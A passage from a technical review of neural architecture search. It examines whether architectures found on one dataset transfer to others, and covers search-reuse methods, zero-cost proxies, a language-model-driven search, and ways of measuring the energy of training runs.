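Most of the 0.7 correlation comes from D and E being bad on both datasets. Among the top three alone, ρ is −0.5. Moving the winner, A, to dataset 2 gives 72%. That is better than picking one architecture at random, which gives 69.4% on average, but worse than training three random architectures on dataset 2 and keeping the best, which gives 73.5% on average.

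### Seven tasks on the same photographs

Duan, Chen and colleagues (2021) trained 7,352 networks on each of seven vision tasks for *TransNAS-Bench-101*. The 51,464 training runs took 193,760 hours on V100 GPUs, or about 8,100 GPU-days. Other researchers can now look up the results instead of repeating the runs.

All seven tasks use the same 120,000 photographs of indoor scenes from 24 buildings, so any difference in ranking comes from the task and not the images. Two of the tasks are naming the objects in a picture and naming the type of room, which are both classification. The others are estimating the 3D box that outlines the room, working out how nine shuffled tiles were arranged, compressing and rebuilding the image (autoencoding), predicting which way each surface faces, and labelling every pixel (semantic segmentation). Each network has a backbone, which the search designs, and an output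 part suited to the task.

The backbones come from two search spaces. The first has a fixed skeleton and 4,096 possible cells, since each cell has six edges with four possible operations per edge (4^6). The second has a fixed building block and 3,256 possible skeletons, which differ in depth, where they shrink the image and where they double the channels.

In the skeleton space, Spearman correlations between tasks ranged from 0.43 to 0.82. The correlation between autoencoding and semantic segmentation was 0.69 in the skeleton space but only 0.10 in the cell space. When Duan and colleagues kept only the top half of the networks, the correlations dropped sharply, and some fell below zero.

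Part of this drop is expected, since rankings also change between training runs on a single task, as Yang and colleagues had found for DARTS architectures. In *NATS-Bench*, a benchmark for image classification, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2020) ranked the top fifth of their cells by one training run each, and again by the average of several runs on the same dataset. The Kendall correlation between the two rankings was only 0.70 to 0.77.

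Duan and colleagues then compared ways of reusing earlier work. Their measure was the percentile of the chosen network, meaning the share of networks in the space that it beats, averaged over every task except the tile puzzle:

| Method | Cell space | Skeleton space |
|---|---|---|
| Best network from another task, moved directly | 77.2 | 83.6 |
| Random search, 50 networks | 97.9 | 98.2 |
| Reinforcement learning from scratch | 98.1 | 98.3 |
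| Reinforcement learning, controller pre-trained on the tile puzzle | 94.9 | 97.8 |
| Evolution from scratch | 99.1 | 98.7 |
| Evolution, starting from good tile-puzzle networks | 99.0 | 99.1 |

Transferring the best network directly to the new task gave much worse results than random search on that task. The comparison is uneven, though, because random search trains 50 networks on the new task and direct transfer trains only one. For segmentation, at about six GPU-hours per network, that is 300 GPU-hours against six. On average, the best of k random networks beats a share k / (k + 1) of the space. For 50 networks that is 98.0%, which matches the measured results. By the same formula, a transferred network does about as well as the best of three random networks in the cell space and the best of five in the skeleton space.

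Transferring the search policy worked better than transferring an architecture. The controller was first trained on the tile puzzle, the quickest task to train on, and then on the new task. It still did worse in both search spaces than a controller trained from scratch, and Duan and colleagues suspect that it had overfitted to the puzzle. Starting an evolutionary search from the ten best puzzle networks helped a little in one space and not at all in the other.

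### Photographs and other kinds of data

Most earlier evidence that rankings carry over came from cells on small image datasets. Dong and colleagues trained 15,625 cells on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a shrunken ImageNet with 120 classes and images of 16 by 16 pixels. The cells ranked much the same on all three, but the correlation fell sharply among the best cells. The team also took one good cell and varied the number of channels in five parts of the network. The resulting 32,768 networks ranked quite differently from one dataset to the next. Dong and colleagues warn that the top architecture on one dataset is not guaranteed to do well on another. *Are Neural Architecture Search Benchmarks Well Designed?* (2023) also reports high correlations for cells across the three datasets, though the shrunken ImageNet agreed least with the others.

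Tu, Khodak and colleagues (2021), in *NAS-Bench-360*, moved well away from this setting. Their benchmark has ten tasks, from about 1,100 examples to a million:

- two image tasks: ordinary CIFAR-100 and photographs projected onto a sphere;
- signals over time: hand gestures from muscle activity (NinaPro), sound events, heart recordings and satellite measurements of land cover;
- scientific problems: the flow of a fluid (Darcy Flow), distances within proteins, cosmic rays in telescope images and the activity of DNA sequences.

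Tu and colleagues took the 15,625 cells that Dong and colleagues had used and trained each one once on NinaPro and once on Darcy Flow. The rankings on these tasks were uncorrelated with the ranking on CIFAR-100, and the operations that helped most were different too. Because each cell was trained only once per task, and NinaPro and Darcy Flow have only 3,956 and 1,100 examples, noise must account for some of the disagreement. I would therefore not read this as proof that the cells' performance is unrelated across tasks. Still, the CIFAR-100 ranking would not have helped a team choose a cell for a muscle-signal problem.

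Photographs can disagree as well. Tuggener, Schmidhuber and Stadelmann (2021), in *Is it enough to optimize CNN architectures on ImageNet?*, sampled 500 image networks of similar compute but different depths and widths, and trained them on ImageNet and eight other datasets. The study took only 85 GPU-days because the networks were small. The last column below compares each dataset with a version of ImageNet cut down to a similar number of classes:

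| Dataset | Classes | Spearman correlation with ImageNet | With cut-down ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insects | 291 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Skin lesions | 7 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Coral reefs | 9 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Cracks in concrete | 2 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | −0.10 | 0.45 |
| Natural scenes | 6 | −0.38 | 0.19 |
| Power lines | 2 | −0.44 | 0.29 |

Nearly every network got almost all the concrete images right, so their ranking on that task means little. The power line result is more worrying, because choosing a network by its ImageNet score would be worse than choosing at random. Depth explains some of this, since the best ImageNet networks had at least ten blocks, while the best ones for power lines, natural scenes and CIFAR-100 had fewer than ten.

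Tuggener and colleagues trained on ImageNet for only ten epochs, so their ImageNet ranking may differ from the one that full training would give. Still, their study is consistent with the finding of Dong and colleagues that the best size and shape for a network depend on the dataset more than the best wiring of its cells does.

### The search space carries assumptions about the data

Rerunning the search on the new dataset can help only if the search space contains an architecture that suits the task. The DARTS operations are small convolutions and pooling, which suit local patterns in photographs. In the fluid problem, distant points affect each other, and the expert-designed network uses Fourier operations, which combine information from the whole grid. That network had an error of 0.008, while Tu and colleagues got 0.026 by running GAEA, a newer DARTS algorithm, directly on the fluid data.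 On NinaPro, the same method had an error of 17.7%, compared with 6.8% for an ordinary image network used without any search.

Better search algorithms did not make up for a poor search space. In one search space that Tu and colleagues tested, random search did about as well as the original weight-sharing method. AMBER, a method for one-dimensional data such as DNA, beat GAEA on its target tasks. AMBER uses ENAS, an older search algorithm than GAEA's, but its search space includes wider convolutions.

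*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* criticizes the need for people to rebuild the search space for each new task, and uses a language model to do it instead. The model designs a network and a list of alternative parts, and an ordinary search then combines them. For the fluid problem, all three language models tested proposed Fourier networks. On CIFARTile, a task that involves counting the different classes in four tiled photographs, random search over 160 networks in a space built this way had an error of 11.3%, compared with 69.1% for random search over 1,000 networks in a very general space made of basic operations.

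### Scores and shared weights belong to one dataset

A candidate's score depends on the dataset and on the proxy. Tuggener and colleagues showed how much the number of classes can matter by deleting classes from ImageNet. With 100 classes left, the networks ranked almost as they did on the full set, but with two left, the ranking was practically unrelated to the original.

Proxies for an architecture's performance can also work well on one task and poorly on another. *CoRA-NAS* (2026) describes a ranking method that needs little compute, whose correlation with true performance was at least 0.715 on the vision benchmarks but only about 0.3 on a set of recurrent language cells. In tests by Tu and colleagues, TE-NAS, which scores networks without training them, beat GAEA on the fluid and muscle-signal tasks but lost to it on the spherical photographs.

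*Generic Neural Architecture Search via Regression* (2021), by contrast, argues that the principles behind good networks are similar across tasks. It reports a correlation of 0.81 on language cells for a proxy that the method searches for. But this search requires networks with known accuracy (20 in these experiments), so a new kind of task still needs some training runs.

Weight sharing ties the search to its dataset even more closely. The supernet's weights are filters fitted to particular images, and its last layer has one output per class. A supernet trained on CIFAR-10 therefore scores architectures only on CIFAR-10, and it must be trained again for a new dataset. The search can also turn out differently on another dataset. Dong and colleagues saw the skip-connection failure on CIFAR-10, but DARTS did relatively well on CIFAR-100 and the shrunken ImageNet, which they credit to the larger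 amount of search data. Tu and colleagues saw DARTS pick convolutions on the fluid problem, though it still did worse than the best methods that train each network separately.

### Different inputs, outputs, hardware and goals

Some search programs cannot run on a new task's data. Geada, Towers and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Use of Previously Unseen Neural Architecture Search Datasets*, ran a competition in which entrants could not see the final datasets. One dataset encoded chess positions as images with 12 channels, one for each type and colour of piece, and several programs failed on it because they accepted only one or three channels. The best method also varied between datasets. DrNAS, a relative of DARTS, was 11 points less accurate than PC-DARTS, another relative, on CIFARTile, but more accurate at identifying which country a satellite image showed.

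Geada and colleagues found the same pattern with fixed networks. AlexNet, a design from 2012, was the most accurate of seven well-known image networks on three of the eight datasets. They trained all seven networks the same way, which may have lowered the accuracy of the newer ones.

A new type of output can also change which parts are useful. According to *Are Neural Architecture Search Benchmarks Well Designed?*, convolutions fill 42% of the places in the best TransNAS-Bench-101 cells for autoencoding. The share is highest for semantic segmentation, at 66% or more.

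Even with the same data, a different goal gives a different network. Dey, Kanala and colleagues (2020), in *Deep-n-Cheap*, searched for networks that minimise

(1 − validation accuracy) + w × (training time per epoch ÷ a reference time)

where the user sets w. On CIFAR-10, w = 0 gave a network with 14 convolutional layers, 93.7% accuracy and 10 seconds per epoch. With w = 10, the search chose four layers, which reached 83.8% and took 3 seconds. Training time also depends on the machine. Changing the batch size, for example, affects it more on a GPU than on a CPU, so a design that trains quickly on one may not be the best choice for the other.

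### Where reuse works

Dey and colleagues also had some of the best results with reuse. They moved architectures between CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, and searched again only for the learning rate, weight decay and batch size. Architectures moved between the two CIFAR datasets often beat those found on the target dataset itself. So did almost every architecture moved from CIFAR-100 to Fashion-MNIST, probably because the CIFAR-100 architectures were bigger. Moving architectures in the other direction lowered accuracy a little, since the Fashion-MNIST networks had only one or two million weights.

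*Boosting Order-Preserving and Transferability for Neural Architecture Search* (2024) compares the ten best architectures from an ImageNet search with ten random ones. The searched architectures were better on average, by 0.5% on CIFAR-100 and 0.9% on a 100-class version of ImageNet, but the order within the top ten changed. An old search can therefore narrow the choice of architecture for a new dataset, but it can't be relied on to identify the best one.

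The successful transfers stay close to the original task, with the same kind of input and output. For example, Google found the Evolved Transformer on translation and later used it in a chatbot. This similarity is not enough, as the DARTS language cell and the power line images show. It also helps to move only the cell or the general layout, then set the depth, width and training settings again for the new data. NASNet's designers did this when they stacked more cells for ImageNet, whereas Tuggener and colleagues moved each network with its depth and width fixed. When the number of classes differs, a simple improvement is to choose the architecture on a version of ImageNet with fewer classes, which raised the average correlation in their study from 0.19 to 0.51.

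Whether to reuse a design also depends on how much accuracy the user needs. If the results of Duan and colleagues are typical, a team that can do only one training run on a new task is better off using the old design. With ten runs, random search should beat the old design, reaching about the 91st percentile on average. The team can still include the old design among the ten.

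## 2017 to 2026: Methods that reuse earlier searches

Moving an architecture to a new dataset takes almost no computation, but the results in the transfer benchmarks were often mediocre. Researchers have therefore tried to reuse other parts of an earlier search, such as its record of which designs did well or the weights it trained. Others reuse nothing and instead reduce the computation each new search needs, either by scoring networks without training them or by having a language model design them. Almost all of these methods still search again for every new dataset, and the reported compute for most of them leaves out a large amount of earlier computation.

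### One controller for several tasks

Zoph and Le's controller began each task with random weights. *Transfer Learning to Learn with Multitask Neural Model Search* (Wong and Gesmundo, 2017) trained one controller on two tasks at once and then moved it to two new ones. Each task has its own embedding, a list of 25 numbers learned along with the controller's weights. The controller receives this embedding with every input, so it can make different choices for different tasks.

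Rewards run higher on easy tasks, so Wong and Gesmundo rescale them before updating the controller:

adjusted reward = (R − b) / b

Here R is the reward and b is the baseline from Zoph and Le's search, averaged separately for each task. A reward of 0.55 on a task that averages 0.50 and a reward of 0.88 on one that averages 0.80 both become 0.1, so neither task dominates the training.

The two training tasks were to tell positive English sentences from negative ones and to tell Spanish words from English, German and Japanese ones. The new tasks were to judge 50,000 English film reviews and 3,878 Spanish ones. For each new task, the pre-trained controller kept its weights and got a new embedding. It proposed better networks from the start than a controller with random weights did, and it found good ones sooner. The best networks from the two controllers were about equally accurate.

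It is unclear how much computation this saved, because Wong and Gesmundo show the speed-up only as curves, without GPU time, and do not report the computation used for training on the first two tasks. The setting was also easy. The search space had 15,360 combinations, but most differ only in training settings and in the choice of word vectors (ready-made lists of numbers that represent words). There were only 20 architectures, from five depths and four widths.

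### XferNAS: 6 GPU-days instead of 200

A search can also carry over a predictor of accuracy. NAO, a 2018 search method, turns each architecture into a list of numbers, trains a small network to predict accuracy from that list, and then shifts the numbers in the direction that raises the prediction. Wistuba (2019), in *XferNAS*, splits the predictor in two:

predicted accuracy on task i = u(a) + r_i(a)

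The function u is the same for every task and estimates how good architecture a is in general. The function r_i corrects that estimate for task i. A search on a new task starts with u alone and adds the correction once some candidates have finished training on that task.

To fit u, Wistuba trained 200 random architectures for 100 epochs each on each of four image datasets (CIFAR-100, house numbers, clothing and quick drawings). The search on CIFAR-10 then trained 33 candidates in 6 GPU-days, while NAO had trained 1,000 in 200 GPU-days. Each candidate took about 0.2 GPU-days in both searches, so the saving comes almost entirely from training fewer candidates.

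The small version of the network found by XferNAS had an error of 3.37% with 4.5 million weights, against 3.18% for a NAO network with 10.6 million. The largest version, trained with cutout, reached 1.99% with 69.5 million weights, against 2.11% for NAO with 128 million. The search also did better than direct transfer, in which the best of the 200 CIFAR-100 architectures had an error of 4.14% on CIFAR-10. XferNAS chose from 19 operations and NAO from 11, so the comparison with NAO doesn't isolate the effect of reuse.

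The 6 GPU-days do not include the compute used for the 800 source architectures. These took about 0.2 GPU-days each, or about 160 in total, which brings the first search to about 166 GPU-days, not far below NAO's 200. Later searches could reuse the same 800 results and would take 6 GPU-days each.

Even so, 200 GPU-days may be the wrong baseline. Wistuba also varied the number of CIFAR-10 architectures the predictor was trained on. After about 150 of them, or 30 GPU-days, the source results no longer improved its predictions. Compared with a 30-GPU-day search that uses no earlier results, XferNAS saves 24 GPU-days per dataset, so it would take about seven new datasets to offset the 160 GPU-days.

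### QuaNAS: how far to trust earlier searches

XferNAS has no step that checks, before the search starts, whether the earlier tasks are a good guide to the new one. Satria, Sunaryono and colleagues (2026), in *QuaNAS*, add one. Their method, from October 2026, needs a library of earlier results in the same search space and works like this:

1. For each earlier dataset, a simple model gives every design option a score, such as a bonus for 5×5 filters in the second stage. It fits these scores to the ranks of the accuracies, so easy and hard datasets can be pooled. Averaging over the library gives each new candidate x a score a(x) before any training.
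2. The program hides each library dataset in turn and checks how well the others predict it. The result is a weight μ_a, which was 0.75 for text networks, 0.56 for convolutional networks and only 0.09 for tabular data (rows and columns). If the weight is zero or negative, the search ignores a(x).
3. Zero-cost proxies, which are scores computed on an untrained network, supply a second score, s(x), for the fifth of the candidates that a(x) ranks highest.
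4. The search briefly trains the candidate with the best combined score, updates its model and picks the next one.

The model behind the last step is

f(x) = β_a × a(x) + β_s × s(x) + β_0 + g(x)

where f(x) is the candidate's predicted standing and g(x) is a Gaussian process, a statistical model that here expects architectures with similar designs to do similarly well. The β weights are uncertain. β_a starts from a normal distribution centred on μ_a with variance 1, and each new result shifts it. Leaving out the other terms, the updated weight is

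(μ_a / 1 + b / v) / (1 / 1 + 1 / v)

where b is the weight that the new results alone suggest and v is the variance of that estimate. Suppose a text search starts at 0.75, and its first results suggest 0.1 with a variance of 0.25. The weight drops to (0.75 + 0.4) / 5 = 0.23, and the search relies much less on the library from then on.

Satria and colleagues settled the method on 35 sets of results, froze it, and ran it once on 12 datasets that they had not used before: four of images, two of time series, three of text and three tabular. For each one they had already trained every candidate briefly (600 of them, or 3,456 for tabular data), so a search only had to look up results and add the recorded times. They measured how long it took to bring the regret down to 0.05:

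regret = (best accuracy − best found so far) / (best accuracy − median accuracy)

On Imagenette, a set of everyday photographs, the best candidate reached 77.91% accuracy and the median candidate was 6.03 points lower, so a search had to come within 0.30 points of the best.

| Method | Uses the library | Mean time to target (seconds) | Time for all 100 trainings (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RGPE | yes | 146 | not given |
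| QuaNAS | yes | 197 | 914 |
| Gaussian process alone | no | 299 | not given |
| Evolution with zero-cost proxies | no | 589 | 981 |
| Regularized evolution (the AmoebaNet method) | no | 677 | 695 |
| Local search | no | 817 | 660 |
| Random search | no | 1,001 | 602 |
| Search over mixtures of proxies | no | 1,042 | 1,255 |
| Ranking by all proxies together | no | 1,068 | 1,356 |

QuaNAS was 3.0 to 5.4 times faster than the six lowest-ranked methods. It was only 1.5 times faster than its own Gaussian process without the library, which is a better test of what reuse adds. RGPE, an older method for tuning training settings, was faster than QuaNAS with the same library. RGPE keeps a separate model for each earlier dataset and weights each model by how well it ranks the new results. The two methods had the same regret averaged over the whole search (0.058), though QuaNAS did better on tabular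 data.

The times also include a penalty for runs that never reached the target, which count as slightly longer than the longest search on that dataset. The penalty applied to 11% of QuaNAS runs and to 31% to 47% of the runs of its five main rivals.

With a full budget of 100 trainings, QuaNAS takes longer than random search, local search or regularized evolution. It concentrates on strong candidates, which tend to be bigger and slower to train, and it spends an average of 83 seconds on proxies before the first training. Its advantage therefore depends on stopping early. In practice, users don't know the best accuracy in advance, so they can't tell when the search has reached the target, but they could fix a small budget instead. After 25 trainings, the average regret was 0.054 for QuaNAS and between 0.182 and 0.250 for the five main rivals.

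These times exclude building the library. A short training takes about six seconds, so 600 of them take an hour. If the 15 earlier datasets in the convolutional library each had 600 candidates, the library took about 15 hours to build. QuaNAS saves eight minutes per search compared with regularized evolution, so it would need more than 100 searches to make up for that. A team that has already run earlier searches could use their results as a library without more training, but it would be a worse library, because a normal search leaves perhaps 100 results, mostly for designs it favoured, while the library here holds results for whole pools of candidates.

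The library can sometimes replace the search. In one test, Satria and colleagues fully trained only the candidate with the best combined score. It beat a standard network, or matched it to within half a percentage point, on 9 of the 12 datasets, the same number as the full search. On a collection of newsgroup posts, it was 12.5 points worse than fastText, a simple text classifier. The full search was also worse than fastText there, by 4.2 points, because networks like fastText rank too low after short training. The candidates most like it ranked no higher than 282nd of 600 after five epochs, although fastText was the most accurate after full training.

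The check in step 2 compares the earlier datasets only with each other, so it can miss a new dataset that differs from all of them. In a test where the library held only time series and the new task was images, or the reverse, the earlier datasets were consistent with each other and the library passed. The average regret was then 0.108, compared with 0.061 for RGPE.

### Reusing trained weights

A supernet contains trained weights for every candidate, so keeping it saves more computation than keeping a list of scores. Once-for-All (2020) trains one supernet on ImageNet and then picks a different part of it for each phone or processor. Training starts with the largest network and gradually adds versions with fewer layers, fewer channels and smaller filters, until the parts work well without separate training. A new device then requires a new search but no new supernet, although the supernet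 still fits only the dataset it was trained on.

Lu, Sreekumar and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Architecture Transfer*, adapt such a supernet to new datasets. The method starts with 300 random sub-networks and repeats four steps 30 times:

1. It measures the accuracy of the sub-networks on the new dataset, using the supernet's weights.
2. It fits a predictor that estimates accuracy from the layout alone, which takes under a minute.
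3. An evolutionary search uses the predictor to look for sub-networks that are accurate and need little arithmetic, and the best ones join the list of 300.
4. The supernet trains for five more epochs on the new images, using mainly the options that are common in the list. If 210 of the 300 use a 5×5 filter in some layer, about 70% of the training batches do too.

The method saves computation in the last step by training only the promising part of the supernet. One run also returns networks ranging from small and fast to large and accurate.

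Lu and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet and ten smaller image datasets, which ranged from 2,040 training photographs of flowers to 180,000 general images. Each of the ten took slightly under a day on eight RTX 2080 Ti cards. On CIFAR-10, the chosen network reached 98.4% accuracy with 468 million multiply-adds per image, compared with 97.3% and 595 million for DARTS. Part of the accuracy gain comes from extra data, because the chosen network started with weights trained on ImageNet, while DARTS started with random weights.

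The networks for the ten datasets looked quite different at the same size, which fits the benchmark evidence that no single design suits every dataset. The method also worked for labelling every pixel in street scenes, where it matched the accuracy of an earlier searched network with less than a quarter of the arithmetic.

The costs, in GPU-hours, come from the comparison by Lu and colleagues:

| Method and dataset | Supernet | Search | Final training or tuning | Total |
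|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once-for-All, ImageNet | 1,200 | 40 | 75 | 1,315 |
| Neural Architecture Transfer, ImageNet | 1,200 | 150 | 75 | 1,425 |
| Neural Architecture Transfer, CIFAR-10 | not counted | 150 | none | 150 |
| DARTS, CIFAR-10 | none | 96 | 36 | 132 |

On CIFAR-10 the method uses 1,350 GPU-hours including the supernet, ten times as much as DARTS. The CIFAR-10 row leaves out the supernet, which makes the two methods look about equal. Dividing the supernet's compute among the ten new datasets adds 120 GPU-hours to each, for a total of 270 per dataset, still twice the DARTS figure. A lab that can download an existing supernet needs only 150 GPU-hours per dataset.

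The comparison also leaves out the training runs used to choose the predictor. Lu and colleagues trained 350 architectures on ImageNet for 150 epochs each, then tuned every one on the ten other datasets. At only 3.4 GPU-hours each, the ImageNet runs alone would have matched the supernet's 1,200 GPU-hours. They must have taken far longer, since Liu and colleagues needed 12 GPU-days to train one DARTS network on ImageNet.

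### Scores for untrained networks

Zero-cost proxies replace candidate training, the part of a search that uses the most compute, with a score. Despite the name, computing the score takes a little time. *InTrain* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a recent example. To compute its score, a program fills a network with random weights, feeds it 64 images of random noise with random labels, and runs one forward and one backward pass.

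The forward pass measures how much variety each layer keeps. A layer with C channels produces C numbers at every position in an image, and the program computes the covariance matrix of these numbers, which records how they vary together. The eigenvalues λ of that matrix give the amount of variation in each independent direction. The participation ratio turns them into an effective number of directions:

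PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

If a layer has four channels and all four eigenvalues are 1, PR is 16 / 4 = 4, so the layer uses all four directions. If the eigenvalues are 3, 1, 0 and 0, PR is 16 / 10 = 1.6. The capacity γ is the sum of log PR over all layers.

The backward pass measures whether the network is likely to train smoothly. For each group of weights, the program divides the standard deviation of the gradients by the largest gradient and caps the result at 1. A low value means that a few weights receive nearly all of the adjustment. The sum over all the groups is o, and the final score for a network with L layers is

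score = γ × (1 + o) / log(L + 1)

Zhou and colleagues multiply the two parts because a network needs both. On the 15,625 cells of NAS-Bench-201, the product had a Kendall correlation of 0.67 with the true CIFAR-10 accuracy. The parts alone gave 0.61 and 0.63, and their sum gave 0.59.

Counting a network's arithmetic operations, an even simpler method, gave a correlation of 0.62. On the benchmark's two other image datasets, the new score's correlation was 0.67, while the operation count's fell to 0.59 and 0.55. An evolutionary search for ImageNet using the new score found a network with 78.9% accuracy in 0.4 GPU-days. Three other zero-cost methods with the same operation budget reached 78.1% to 78.8%. The 0.4 GPU-days exclude the winning network's full ImageNet training, which now takes far more compute than the search.

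Using noise as input also limits the score. Because it doesn't depend on the data, two datasets with the same image size and number of classes get the same ranking of architectures, and rerunning the search on the second would give more or less the same answer as on the first. This does little harm on NAS-Bench-201, where the cells rank much alike on all three datasets, but no fixed ranking could also suit the muscle-signal and fluid-flow tasks of Tu and colleagues.

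Satria and colleagues tested seven other zero-cost proxies on their 12 datasets. The best proxy varied by dataset, and its Kendall correlation with accuracy after short training ranged from 0.06 to 0.55. On five datasets, including all three text datasets, the best proxy's correlation was at most 0.30. On each text dataset, the best proxy was the number of weights. One proxy had a correlation of −0.39 on a set of product reviews.

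The 35 earlier sets of results looked similar. Each proxy was the best on at least one set, and on 19 sets at least one proxy had a negative correlation. Proxies may still be useful as a fallback. Without them, QuaNAS reached its target in 133 seconds instead of 197, but its average regret rose from 0.058 to 0.079, mainly because of one credit-default dataset.

### Language models that design the candidates

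The method in *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, from July 2026, takes nothing from earlier searches. What it reuses is the published research that its language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, learned from. It runs in three phases:

1. The language model examines the data, proposes up to eight architectures at a time with training settings for each, and writes the code. Every candidate trains for 30% of its planned epochs, with a limit of one hour, and the model sees the results before proposing more. After at most 160 candidates, the eight best train fully and the winner becomes the seed.
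2. The language model divides the seed into as many as 20 slots and writes up to eight alternatives for each.
3. Regularized evolution searches the combinations, again with at most 160 candidates, and the eight best train fully.

The method beat the best published result on 11 of 17 tasks. Here are six of them, with the cost of each run:

| Task | Best published result | Language-model method | GPU-hours | Cost |
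|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (error) | 19.39% | 15.50% | 285 | $37.00 |
| Photographs on a sphere (error) | 48.23% | 38.71% | 353 | $51.94 |
| Fluid flow (relative error) | 0.008 | 0.006 | 233 | $36.80 |
| Muscle signals (error) | 6.37% | 8.04% | 9 | $11.64 |
| CIFARTile (error) | 7.72% | 8.48% | 367 | $96.64 |
| Satellite images by country (error) | 3.97% | 0.97% | 239 | $69.76 |

A language model could remember good designs for public benchmarks. Seven of the tasks guard against this by giving the model only the shapes of the inputs and outputs, the loss, and whether a higher or lower score is better. The model could still examine the data, but it identified the subject of only one task, chess. It got the best result on three of the seven.

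The table shows single runs. On spherical photographs, the average error over ten runs was higher, at 45.21%, but still better than the earlier best. In repeated runs on six tasks, the third phase, evolution, significantly improved on the language model's own best design on three tasks and made no significant difference on the other three. Weaker language models also designed good seeds, but some wrote faulty alternatives for the slots, and evolution then made the result worse.

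Some of the gain comes from the training settings, as in many earlier search papers. On spherical photographs, the final architecture had an error of 38.71% with its own settings, compared with 66.37% for the network from einspace, an evolutionary search that starts from a standard network. With einspace's fixed settings, the final architecture's error was 58.83%, so most of the 28-point lead came from settings that suited the new architecture. The new architectures still beat einspace on four of six tasks with the fixed settings.

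The 17 runs cost $988, an average of $58 each, ranging from $11.64 for muscle signals to $101.78 for heart recordings. The language model accounts for $220. The rest is rental of an eight-GPU machine at $0.649 an hour, or about 8 cents per GPU-hour. At that rate, Zoph and Le's 537,600 GPU-hours would cost about $44,000. The figure of $350,000 comes from using the price of the whole machine as the price of one GPU.

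The price is low more because the graphics cards were old and cheap than because the search was small. On the ten tasks where both figures exist, the language-model method used about 3,400 GPU-hours and GAEA, the newer DARTS algorithm, used 317, though on a different card. Each task also needs a new search that reuses nothing from earlier ones.

The $988 excludes the repeated runs and the side experiments. At the same prices, nine more runs on each of the six repeated tasks would cost about $2,600. The $988 also excludes the cost of training the language model, except for any share included in the price per token.

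## 2022 to 2026: Energy measured with meters and benchmarks

Most energy figures for architecture searches are estimates that multiply running time by a GPU's rated power. This method is crude for a search because candidate networks differ in size, and a small one can leave most of a large GPU idle. Since 2022, several groups have measured the energy of individual training runs, and two benchmarks now give a training energy for every architecture in their search spaces. The measurements also have errors, and one figure appears to be wrong by a factor of 1,000.

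### The sensor on the card

The simplest instrument for measuring energy is the power sensor built into the graphics card. Nvidia cards have had one since the K20, which is from the same generation as the K40s that Zoph and Le used. Software reads the sensor through the NVML library or through nvidia-smi, a command-line tool that uses NVML. To calculate energy, a program logs the power several times a second, multiplies each reading by the time until the next one and adds up the results.

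Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested the built-in power sensor on more than 70 GPUs against an external meter. Nvidia gives the error as 5 watts either way, but they found 5%, or 35 watts on a card drawing 700. On the A100 and H100, the sensor measures power for only a quarter of the running time. Readings for the same 325-millisecond program on an A100 ranged from 80 to 200 watts, depending on which moments the sensor sampled. According to *PowerSensor3* (2025), the sensor also updates its reading only about ten times a second. Training repeats the same steps thousands of times, so the errors should mostly average out over a long run, but readings from a short test can be badly wrong.

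### Metering the machine, and CodeCarbon

A meter at the power supply catches everything the machine uses, including fans and conversion losses, but it can't tell which part belongs to the training run. Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, put a laboratory meter on a server with four H100s and found the GPU's share by subtraction:

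P_GPU = P_total − P_CPU − P_memory − P_busy

The processor and memory figures come from Intel's built-in counters, and P_busy is the power drawn by everything else in the server. P_busy was 783 watts when the machine was idle, 811 while it calculated prime numbers and 941 in a stress test. The energy calculations use the 811-watt figure. The choice matters because one H100 drew only 146 to 305 watts in the training runs.

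CodeCarbon is a free program that logs energy while other code runs. It adds the GPU's reading, the processor's counter and an estimate for memory (3 watts per 8 GB), then multiplies the sum by the data centre's PUE. On this server, with 2,000 GB of memory, it estimated 750 watts for memory that drew 12. It also left out the 811 watts used by the rest of the server. These two errors nearly cancelled, so before the PUE step its total was at most 10.3% off the meter.

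The same does not happen on an ordinary workstation, because it has much less memory. In *Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption*, Fischer (2025) plugged a machine with an RTX 4090 into a household energy meter and used a camera to read the display before and after each run. Across 30 image classifiers and 20 language models, CodeCarbon's readings were consistently 20% to 30% lower than the meter's.

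Fischer also tested a static estimate, which assumes that the GPU always draws 300 watts. It ranged from 40% too high for small models to 40% too low for large ones. The highest draw on the meter was 534 watts. When the models ran on the CPU alone, nearly all the errors of both methods were more than ten times larger. All these runs took place on a single machine with models that were already trained, so the percentages may not hold for training. The 126 MWh estimate for Zoph and Le's search is also a static estimate.

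### EC-NAS and EA-HAS-Bench

Adding energy to a benchmark's table of results is expensive, so EC-NAS and EA-HAS-Bench both measure a sample and predict the rest:

| Benchmark | Size | Energy measured | Energy predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| EC-NAS, cells of up to 7 nodes | About 423,000 architectures | 4,310 architectures | The full table, by a small neural network |
| EC-NAS, cells of up to 4 or 5 nodes | Much smaller | 4 epochs of every architecture | Longer runs, by scaling up |
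| EA-HAS-Bench | 33 billion combinations of architecture and training settings | About 13,900 combinations per dataset | Everything else, by decision trees |

*EC-NAS* (Bakhtiarifard, Igel and Selvan, 2022) added energy figures to NAS-Bench-101, an older table of CIFAR-10 networks that had taken the equivalent of 100 TPU-years to build. It reuses that table's accuracies for 423,000 architectures, each trained for 4, 12, 36 and 108 epochs, which gives more than 1.6 million entries. The team logged GPU, processor and memory power every ten seconds on its own machines and applied a PUE of 1.59. They estimate that predicting energy in the largest space, instead of measuring it, saved about 260 MWh, twice the estimate for Zoph and Le's search.

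In the table, the most accurate networks from the team's own search method reached 94% validation accuracy and used 0.62 kWh each to train. The networks that balanced accuracy against energy use reached 92% and used 0.07 kWh, about a ninth as much.

Dou, Jiang and colleagues (2023) included training settings as well as architectures in *EA-HAS-Bench*, because the number of epochs affects energy as much as the architecture does. They trained random combinations on V100s, with CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet (a reduced ImageNet with 200 classes), and measured energy using only the GPU's own sensor. Their model's energy predictions had a Kendall correlation of 0.69 with the measured values on CIFAR-10 and 0.87 on Tiny ImageNet, so the model ranks about 16% of pairs in the wrong order on CIFAR-10 and about 6% on Tiny ImageNet.

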